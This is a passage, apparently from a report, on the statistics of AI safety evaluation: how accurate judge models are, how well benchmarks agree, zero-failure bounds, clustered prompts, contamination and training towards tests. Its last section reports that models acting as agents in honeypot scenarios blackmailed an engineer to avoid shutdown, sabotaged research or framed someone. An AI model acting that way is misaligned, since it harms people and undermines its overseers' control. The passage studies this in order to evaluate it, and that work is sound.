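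Nobody can tell in advance whether a judge model will miss more violations or raise more false alarms. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three of four judge models missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, one by as much as twenty to one, while ChatGPT did the opposite. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) checked Claude Sonnet 3.5's judgments of 855 answers from assistants with a memory and found 112 false alarms and two misses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that the subject also matters, with judges better at recognising violent content than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

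A judge that did well on one model's answers may do badly on another's. HarmBench's judge agreed with the human majority on 90% of the 596 answers, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on answers to adversarial prompts and found that the same judge's accuracy was as low as 45% on one model and 58% on another. The auditor in case A therefore needs hand-labelled answers from version 4.1 of the assistant. Since that version may have given few or no harmful answers, the auditor should also add some known harmful answers to the scorer's input and count how many it flags.

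Judges can agree with people almost as closely as people agree with each other. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), the judge had a written summary of the unsafe answer to look for, and its kappa with two human annotators was 0.92 and 0.90, compared with 0.94 between the annotators. Without such a summary, judges agree less with people, but people often agree less with each other too. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found agreement of 0.74 between judges and humans and 0.68 between humans, on 80 examples. On one boundary of the severity scale in *MUSE* (2026), agreement was 0.61 between judges and humans and 0.56 between humans. A judge that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other is about as good as it can be. But if people agree only at 0.56, the definition they are applying is probably too vague, and a better judge won't fix that.

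The formula that turns verdicts into a score can mislead even if every verdict is right. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to say whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records found). If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has recall 1 and precision $\pi$, so

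$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527, so the constant answer scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. Averaging accuracy on safe records with accuracy on unsafe records avoids this problem, because the constant answer then scores 0.5.

### Swapping prompts and scorers

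Designers publish a benchmark's prompts and scorer together, so users rarely see how much each contributes to the result. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the prompts from the scorers in five benchmarks to find out. They chose HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions because their designers all drew their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. This shared source is a reason to expect the five to measure much the same thing.

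Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran every set of prompts with every scorer, 25 combinations, on 13 open models. Four were standard chat models, three were versions modified to remove the tendency to refuse, and six were versions that others had trained further, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that answer, so the differences in the table below come entirely from the scoring.

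| Scorer | Judge model | What it looks for | Unsafe rate on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | A specific and convincing answer without a refusal | about 45% |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | An ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | Help that breaks a policy, rated 4 or 5 out of 5 | about 29% |
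| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer affected a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 for scorers and 0.099 for prompts. This comparison is weaker evidence than the table, because the difference held for only 8 of the 13 models, with a p-value of 0.05, and was smaller for the standard chat models than for the altered ones. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive. The standard models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial assistants, whose answers may be easier or harder to score. Each scorer combined a judge model, instructions and a threshold, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the differences.

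JailbreakBench's scorer gave the most consistent results across prompt sets. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to its strict rule, which requires specific harmful details. That is plausible, but if a scorer flags few answers, its results also can't vary as much. Scorers disagreed most about answers to HarmEval's prompts, which its designers had filtered for toxic wording, and least about answers to prompts chosen for having specific answers.

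Scorers disagreed most about borderline replies. For example, a model asked how surveillance cameras could reveal private information might explain the general idea without giving any steps. Some scorers counted this as harmful and others did not. Models also sometimes refuse and then discuss the subject anyway, which a scorer looking for any ethical concern may flag. The company in case A could easily check whether its result of zero depends on how its scorer treats such replies by running a second scorer on the 520 answers it already has.

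### Agreement between benchmarks

Scorers can differ in strictness and still rank models in the same order. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore also compared rankings, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it flagged almost everything. The rankings were stable at the extremes. Gemma-2, a chat model from Google, was always among the three safest, and two of the models with their refusals removed were always among the four least safe. In the middle, one finance model moved by nine places depending on the combination. A benchmark of this kind can identify a model that refuses almost nothing, although that is an easy test. It is less useful to a buyer choosing between two models in the middle of the ranking.

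They then asked whether the benchmarks agree about particular harms, using the multitrait-multimethod test, which Campbell and Fiske devised for psychology in 1959. For fraud, for example, the test involves ranking the models by their fraud scores on each benchmark and correlating the rankings from different benchmarks (1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order). The average of these correlations is the convergent correlation. The discriminant correlation is the average correlation between the fraud ranking and the rankings for every other harm within the same benchmark. If the scores reflect fraud, the convergent correlation should be higher, because changing the benchmark should alter the ranking less than changing the harm.

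| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark | Criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | Yes |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | Yes |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | Yes |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | Yes |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | No |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | No |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | No |
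| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | No |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | No |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | No |

Four of the ten categories met the criterion, but with only 13 models, a margin of 0.003 is too small to justify trusting economic harm scores over malware scores. Agreement between benchmarks was around 0.8 for the concrete harms, much higher than for the last three categories, where it was 0.4 or less. The agreement on concrete harms counts in the benchmarks' favour, because different prompts and scorers produced similar rankings. A privacy score, by contrast, depends heavily on which benchmark produced it.

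Even the passing categories are barely distinct. A correlation of 0.81 between fraud and other harms suggests that the benchmarks mostly measure a general willingness to comply. Including three models with their refusals removed probably raises all of these correlations, since such models would score near the unsafe end for any harm.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison and found less agreement. It covered the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge ranked models similarly, but correlations were often close to zero or negative among safety benchmarks said to measure the same property (refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content). Two benchmarks' agreement was better predicted by a shared score format than by a shared subject, and scoring by a language model was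 the format that mattered most. Two benchmarks may therefore agree partly because they use similar judges.

Weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad. Desai and colleagues compare safety with the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not correlate with one another. Wang and colleagues make a related point about tests of AI agents. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and R-Judge measures whether a model recognises danger in a record of somebody else's actions. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models and the worst rate of recognising harmless records as harmless on R-Judge. Both results can be right, but a developer can't substitute one score for the other. (AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so a clumsy model may do well on it.)

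Two tests that measure the same property should give correlated scores, and sometimes they do. AgentHarm and a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, both measure compliance with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found that AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with jailbreak resistance after adjusting for general knowledge, though with 19 models the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Correlations from small samples of models can be very misleading. An early comparison of seven models suggested a trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

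Generalizability theory, another method from educational testing, puts such disagreement into a single number. *AI Cartography* (2026) explains its coefficient as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between models:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

When the aim is to rank models by their average over several benchmarks, the error term includes any change in a model's rank between benchmarks. A $G$ near 1 means that a different choice of similar benchmarks would give nearly the same ranking. Gringras estimated $G$ at 0.251 for six models on four safety benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite this work as showing "near-zero" generalizability, but the interval in the October 2026 version of Gringras's paper also includes values that would count as very good. The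 estimate supports Gringras's narrower conclusion that nobody should base a release decision on one combined safety score from these benchmarks.

The same theory shows why repeating a test with the same judge can make the results look more reliable than they are. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) gives a worked example with simulated data, in which a judge's ratings have a consistency coefficient of 0.93 from run to run. The coefficient falls to 0.74 once the calculation allows for other judge models and other wordings of the instructions, and extra runs with the same judge barely raise it.

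### Safety scores and general capability

Safety benchmarks might agree with each other because they all measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues made the best-known attempt to check this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most across the models. They used this sum, which captured about 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score. They then correlated the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

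Capability had a correlation of 0.82 with scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and 0.81 with scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated negatively with capability (−0.28 to −0.43), and sycophancy got worse as models became more capable (−0.67). Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability or computing power. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

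They treat a high correlation as a sign that the benchmark probably measures capability. In one of their examples, algebra confirms it. The Brier score is a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and it splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} + \text{refinement}$$

The Brier score's refinement term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, even if its confidence is no better calibrated. The score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone, so comparing models by Brier score mostly means comparing their accuracy.

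Usually no such formula exists, and a high correlation has at least two possible explanations. The benchmark may fail to measure the safety property, or the property may really improve with capability. For example, a camera classifier that gets better at recognising objects in general will probably also get better at recognising workers near a robot arm, which makes the arm safer. Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties improve this way, and advise safety researchers to work on problems that larger models alone won't solve. Their correlations are a good reason to doubt a developer who claims credit for safety work, but a poor reason to reject a claim about a harm rate, because a given harm rate means the same risk to workers whether it came from safety work or a larger model.

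To find out why a benchmark's scores correlate with those of another, somebody has to examine what its items test. Desai and colleagues did this for BBQ, a bias benchmark on which models' accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right response is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ therefore doesn't distinguish bias from poor reasoning, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

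Another approach is to remove the effect of capability statistically and see whether a correlation remains. After Wang and colleagues did this, AgentHarm still had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks. General knowledge alone correlated with that resistance at only 0.08 in the same models. Willingness to comply with harmful requests therefore does not simply reflect capability. Wang and colleagues also found that such correlations depend on which models are included. The correlation between general knowledge and recognising harmless records on R-Judge was 0.85 for the first nine models and 0.16 for twenty. Ren and colleagues' figures describe chat models from 2024 or earlier and may not hold for current ones.

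Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful. They show that designers can separate one safety property from another. Desai and colleagues found that models with high scores for refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on these benchmarks, and that the two kinds of benchmark needed separate explanations more than any other pair. The company in Case A should run an over-refusal benchmark, because an assistant that refused every request would also have given no harmful answers to the 520 requests.

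## Calculating how much a clean test result shows

Suppose the company in case A has checked its scorer and confirmed that all 520 answers were harmless. It still has to calculate which failure rates that result rules out. The calculation is short, but it assumes that the 520 requests were drawn independently from the kinds of request the claim covers, which is often untrue of benchmarks.

### The rule of three

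If an assistant fails on a share $p$ of requests, it gets through one request without failing with probability $1-p$, and through $n$ independent requests with probability $(1-p)^n$. An assistant that fails on 1 in 100 requests would have only a 0.5% chance of giving 520 clean answers. One that fails on 1 in 1,000 would have a 59% chance. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance of happening:

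$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3. Kaur traces the rule to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

For 520 clean answers the limit is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. The company claimed fewer than 1 in 1,000, and the limit is almost six times that rate. Setting $p$ to 0.001 and solving for $n$ shows that the company would need 2,995 clean answers to support its claim. If one answer were harmful, it would need about 4,740 answers in total.

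The 95% describes the method, which sets the limit too low at most one time in twenty. It isn't the probability that this assistant fails on fewer than 1 in 174 requests. Calculating that probability requires a judgment about how plausible each possible failure rate was before the test.

### Comparing two harm rates

Kaur calculates how far a clean result should shift someone's opinion between two rates, an unsafe one $p_u$ and an acceptable one $p_s$. The likelihood ratio compares the chance of a clean result under each:

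$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}$$

Multiplying the odds that the assistant is unsafe by $\Lambda_0$ gives the odds after a clean test. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely that the assistant had the higher rate would still think it about 44% likely, so the test provides almost no evidence. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean answers would cut the odds by a factor of ten.

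The table gives the number of clean, independent answers that each purpose requires. In the rows about odds, the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one.

| Purpose | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds toward safety twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Put the 95% upper limit below the unsafe rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
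| Shift the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Shift the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest shift that one result can produce within a given budget. On a fixed benchmark, zero failures is the most reassuring result possible, so $\Lambda_0$ sets the ceiling for evidence of safety. Converting the scorer's verdicts into grades or averaging them with other scores can't raise this ceiling.

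Showing that one model is safer than another takes many more prompts than showing that one model's harm rate is below a limit such as 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an update has halved the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each version. With 520 prompts per version, the chance is 23%.

### One failure against a clean sheet

If one of the 520 answers had been harmful, the likelihood ratio between the two rates would have been

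$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{p_u}{p_s}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}$$

With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by 1.30, so the failure is stronger evidence. The gap widens as harm becomes rarer. With rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, one failure nearly doubles the odds, while a clean result lowers them by less than 3%.

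The two results are equally strong when the unsafe rate is about $\ln 2 / n$, which for 520 prompts is 0.13%, or 1 in 750. Above that rate, the clean result shifts the odds more. Kaur rightly presents this as a correction to people who think benchmarks are worthless, but at higher rates even a single failure can be evidence for the lower rate. A model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure shifts the odds toward the lower rate nearly sevenfold, compared with fourteenfold for a clean result.

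The calculations so far help choose between two failure rates. If the company had instead claimed that its assistant never gives harmful help, one reproducible failure would refute the claim, and no number of clean answers could prove it.

### Attackers who can tell the models apart

The same formula applies to a team of skilled attackers. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After $n$ failed campaigns, the likelihood ratio is $((1-q_1)/(1-q_0))^n$.

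For Kaur's made-up team from earlier, with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. For a second made-up team, with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.85$, five failed campaigns multiply those odds by only 7.6. Both teams could report a 90% attack success rate against unsafe models, but the second team succeeds almost as often against safe ones, so its failures could easily be bad luck.

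Anyone relying on a failed attack therefore needs both rates. A developer can estimate $q_1$ by having the attackers test a model known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their attackers succeed against them. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. Kaur also warns against counting each message as a trial, since an expert who sends a hundred messages, each informed by the last reply, has run one campaign.

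### Near-duplicate prompts

A request and its paraphrase are not two independent tests. *Intent Laundering* found that more than 45% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench were near-identical to others at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of the same size from a collection of school mathematics problems. Some benchmarks have much less duplication. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, found 38 redundant queries among its 200 on harm, and calculated that treating all 200 as independent would make its uncertainty intervals too narrow by a factor of 1.11.

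Survey statisticians handle clusters of related items with the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho \qquad\qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

Here $m$ is the average cluster size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines $\rho$, the intra-class correlation, as the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters. Every item counts in full if $\rho$ is 0, and each cluster counts as one item if $\rho$ is 1.

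Suppose case A's testers wrote 52 basic requests and worded each one in ten ways, and suppose $\rho$ is 0.1. The design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$, so the 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. By the rule of three, the upper limit rises from 0.57% to 1.1%. If the ten versions of each request always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 52 independent tests and the limit would be 5.6%.

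Kaur says that putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the zero-failure formula gives only a rough guide, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each cluster have its own failure rate. With 52 clusters of ten and $\rho = 0.1$, that model gives a limit of 0.82%. The rough method's limit was too high here, but both limits are well above 0.57%. Under the beta-binomial model, the company would need about 4,300 clean answers instead of 2,995 to support its claim.

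The value of 0.1 for $\rho$ is an assumption that the company can't check from a clean result, because estimating how strongly failures cluster requires some failures. The company has to estimate $\rho$ from an earlier version or a weaker model, and it may be considerably higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), an experiment that tested which people language models mention, measured 0.258 among repeated answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones.

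### Repeated answers to the same prompt

A company that is short of prompts might ask each of its 520 prompts ten times and report 5,200 clean answers. Those answers would be strong evidence about the 520 requests but weak evidence about requests outside the test. Since case A's claim is about the share of harmful replies across many requests, 5,200 different requests answered once each would be much better evidence.

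Sampling a model's answers repeatedly can reveal harmful behavior that a single answer misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples for each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Olmo-3-7B rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%. A persistent user can send the same request many times, so a company worried about such users needs a claim about the chance of at least one harmful reply in many attempts.

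The zero-failure formula works well for one fixed prompt, because repeated answers to it are independent. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula this way and shows its main weakness. At one setting of the model's randomness, the model gave no harmful answers, so the lower limit on the harm rate was zero and only the upper limit was informative. At a higher setting, the same model and prompt produced four harmful answers.

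Angell and colleagues avoid waiting for rare failures by using importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect $k$ answers $x_i$ from the altered model $q$, and weight each by how much less likely the original model was to give it:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that the altered model gives a hundred times as often as the original counts as one hundredth of a failure. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas the rule of three would require 30,000 clean answers. The method needs access to the model's internals, and it can underestimate the risk if the original model has a way of failing that the altered one rarely shows. Nazeri and colleagues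 also steer the model toward harmful answers, but then add up the exact probabilities of the ones they find. The sum can't exceed the true harm probability for that prompt, so it can prove that the risk is at least a certain size but not that it is small.

### Scorer errors

A clean test result limits only the rate of harm that the scorer detects. If the scorer detects a share $s$ of harmful answers, the limit on the actual harm rate is $1/s$ times the limit on the detected rate. One judge tested against human raters found 17% of harmful answers. With that judge, 520 clean verdicts are consistent with a harm rate of 3.4%.

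When the scorer has flagged some answers, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction from medical testing. In terms of harm, it reads:

$$\text{harm rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

Dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the share flagged. With a detection rate of 17% and no false alarms, the divisor is 0.17, so sampling error grows about sixfold. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites an older finding that the corrected figure can be further from the truth, on average, than the uncorrected one. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect used for clustered prompts to repeated verdicts by one judge on the same answer.

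### Stopping rules and multiple categories

The formula assumes that the company fixed the number of prompts in advance and reports the result whatever it is. Suppose instead that whenever the assistant fails, the testers discard the run and start again with new prompts, without changing the assistant. An assistant that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 requests has a 5% chance of passing any one run of 2,995 prompts. Over 14 runs, its chance of passing at least once is 51%. The published result would look the same as an honest one.

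Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good has a similar effect. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) notes that a test designed for a fixed sample produces more false positives when the tester applies it after every batch and stops at the first success. "Anytime-valid" tests keep the error rate below its limit whenever the tester stops. For a zero-failure test, a simple precaution is to decide beforehand that any failure counts permanently against that version.

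A clean result also shows less about each category of request than about the test as a whole. If case A's 520 requests cover 13 kinds of harm with 40 requests each, the upper limit for any one kind is 7.2%. Each of those limits has up to a 5% chance of being too low. To be 95% confident in all 13, the company can use the union bound and allow each an error chance of 0.05/13, which raises the limit for each kind to 13%. The overall limit of 0.57% is still correct for requests in the same mix, but a system within that limit could still have a dangerous weakness in one category.

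### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

Evaluators disagree about how wide an uncertainty interval should be partly because they are measuring different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two of them. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Case A's claim is about generalised accuracy, since it covers all requests of the kinds in the test plan.

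Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, none of them about safety, and compared three methods. The simplest takes the average score and divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$ to get the standard error. The second also works from averages, but asks each question several times and separates the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers. The third is a generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form it assumes that

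$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \text{ability of the model} - \text{difficulty of the question}$$

and treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution.

NIST's *New Report* shows that the three methods gave similar accuracies but different intervals on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. For benchmark accuracy, the simplest method's intervals were much too wide because it allowed for luck in the choice of questions, even though the questions were fixed. For generalised accuracy, its intervals were valid but the widest of the three, and the mixed model's were the narrowest. The mixed model's extra precision depends on additional assumptions, some of which an evaluator can check against the data. Some pairs of AI models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so good evidence that one model is better on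 a given set of questions may not be good evidence that it is better at questions of that kind.

Mixed models can also show where the variation comes from. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. On the penguin questions, the AI models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their performance varied more from question to question. Similarly, a harm rate of 1% could come from a few requests that nearly always lead to harm or from many that occasionally do, and a developer would fix those problems differently.

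These methods don't help much with case A's 520 clean answers. Their standard deviation is zero, so the simplest method would give a harm rate of zero with no uncertainty. A mixed model would have no failures to estimate difficulty from. The exact limit from the zero-failure formula is safer to report.

### Failures too rare to test for

The robot arm's safety claim allowed one blow to a worker in ten million hours. By the rule of three, the factory would need 30 million hours without a blow to support that claim with 95% confidence. One arm working day and night would take about 3,400 years to reach that total, and a thousand arms would take about three and a half years.

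Aviation has stricter targets. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be ten billion hours, so a tester would expect to wait 1.1 million years for a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. By the rule of three, even a target of one failure per billion hours would require three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one copy.

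Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in the same year. They showed that an assessor who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, and then sees the system run for some time without failing, should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify modest confidence in the next thousand hours and almost none in the next billion.

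Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to keep finding and fixing faults, and extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls. When Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs, they found that the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find. The second is to run three separately written programs and let them vote. If each fails once in a million inputs and they fail independently, two will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing whether joint failures are rare enough would again take too long.

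A developer also assumes independence when it multiplies the rate at which a chatbot gives harmful answers by the rate at which a separate filter misses them. Requests worded strangely enough to fool the chatbot may fool the filter too.

### Adding prior evidence

The remaining option is to use evidence from outside the test. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how much this can reduce the test driving needed for self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least that safe, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality.

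Suppose that, before any road tests, an assessor is 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple backup system, which engineers have verified, can always stop it. Zhao and colleagues use only that one belief, and fill in the rest in the way that is least favourable to the car. They put the remaining 10% on a fatality rate at the limit, where failure-free driving is least able to expose it. With prior confidence $\theta$ in the goal $\varepsilon$, and a required limit $p$, the odds that the car meets the limit after $n$ clean miles are

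$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p}\right)^{n}$$

The prior belief gives odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the driving only has to raise the odds by a factor of about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, more than the classical method requires.

The same calculation applies to case A. If the company were 90% confident beforehand that its assistant fails on no more than 1 in 100,000 requests, 755 clean answers would give it 95% confidence in its claim of 1 in 1,000. If it were 10% confident, it would need about 5,200. The smaller figure is only as reliable as the reasons for the 90% confidence, and a language model's developer has nothing comparable to a verified emergency brake to cite. A strong prior also doesn't reduce the testing needed after a failure. For one of the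 limits that Zhao and colleagues considered, a single fatality raised the requirement to 3.9 billion miles even with the 90% belief, compared with 243 million by the classical method.

Updates create a further difficulty, because a test result applies only to the version tested. Zhao and colleagues assume that the old version of the car has driven its 69 million clean miles and calculate how many more the new version needs. It needs none if the assessor is certain that the update made nothing worse, 19 million at 99% confidence, and 170 million at 80%. The last figure is higher than the old version's 69 million because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's design, but has only a weaker belief that the new version is no worse.

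*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes more recent work on using evidence from earlier versions in this way. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) casts doubt on whether this can work for machine learning, because engineers can't explain the models well enough to say what an update has changed. Unless the company in case A can justify its confidence in the update, it will need 2,995 clean answers from version 4.2 itself.

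## Judging whether test behaviour will hold in deployment

Suppose the company in case A collects 2,995 clean answers, confirms that its scorer is accurate, and reports with 95% confidence that version 4.1 gives harmful help on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests. That figure applies to requests from the same source as the test, answered under the same conditions. The public will write different requests and may reach the assistant through different software. Testing more prompts of the same kind won't show whether the rate will hold in deployment, so the company has to judge that separately.

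### Test items in the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which includes published benchmarks. A model that has seen a request next to the approved refusal can repeat the refusal without having learned to handle similar requests. Yu and colleagues say safety benchmarks should treat this contamination, like other familiar machine-learning problems they list, as a safety problem.

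Contamination shows up as a gap between old test items and new ones. Suppose the assistant fails on none of 520 published requests and on six of 520 fresh ones written to the same plan. If the two sets were equally hard, each failure would be equally likely to occur in either set, and all six would be in the fresh set about once in 64 times. But fresh items may be harder, and models in general did worse on ImageNet's rebuilt test set. A drop in one model's score that similar models don't share is better evidence of contamination.

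An auditor can also ask any developer when a model finished pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and when the test was published. If pretraining finished first, the published test could not have been in the pretraining data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how training affects behaviour on a set of ethical dilemmas that Anthropic had published, using two models that had finished pretraining before the dilemmas came out.

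### Training towards the test

A model can also do well on a test because its developer trained it on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues measured the effect of such training. Anthropic had earlier found that models from several developers, acting as agents in fictional companies, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues used three scenarios of this type, in which the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. These scenarios are called honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of runs on average.

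Kutasov and colleagues first generated thousands of scenarios similar to those in the test and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation. The misbehaviour rate on the test fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of that data. But training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits that covered other situations. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

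A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, produced the same improvement on the honeypots. This set had 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of about 85 million, and the resulting model also did best on an older version of the audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

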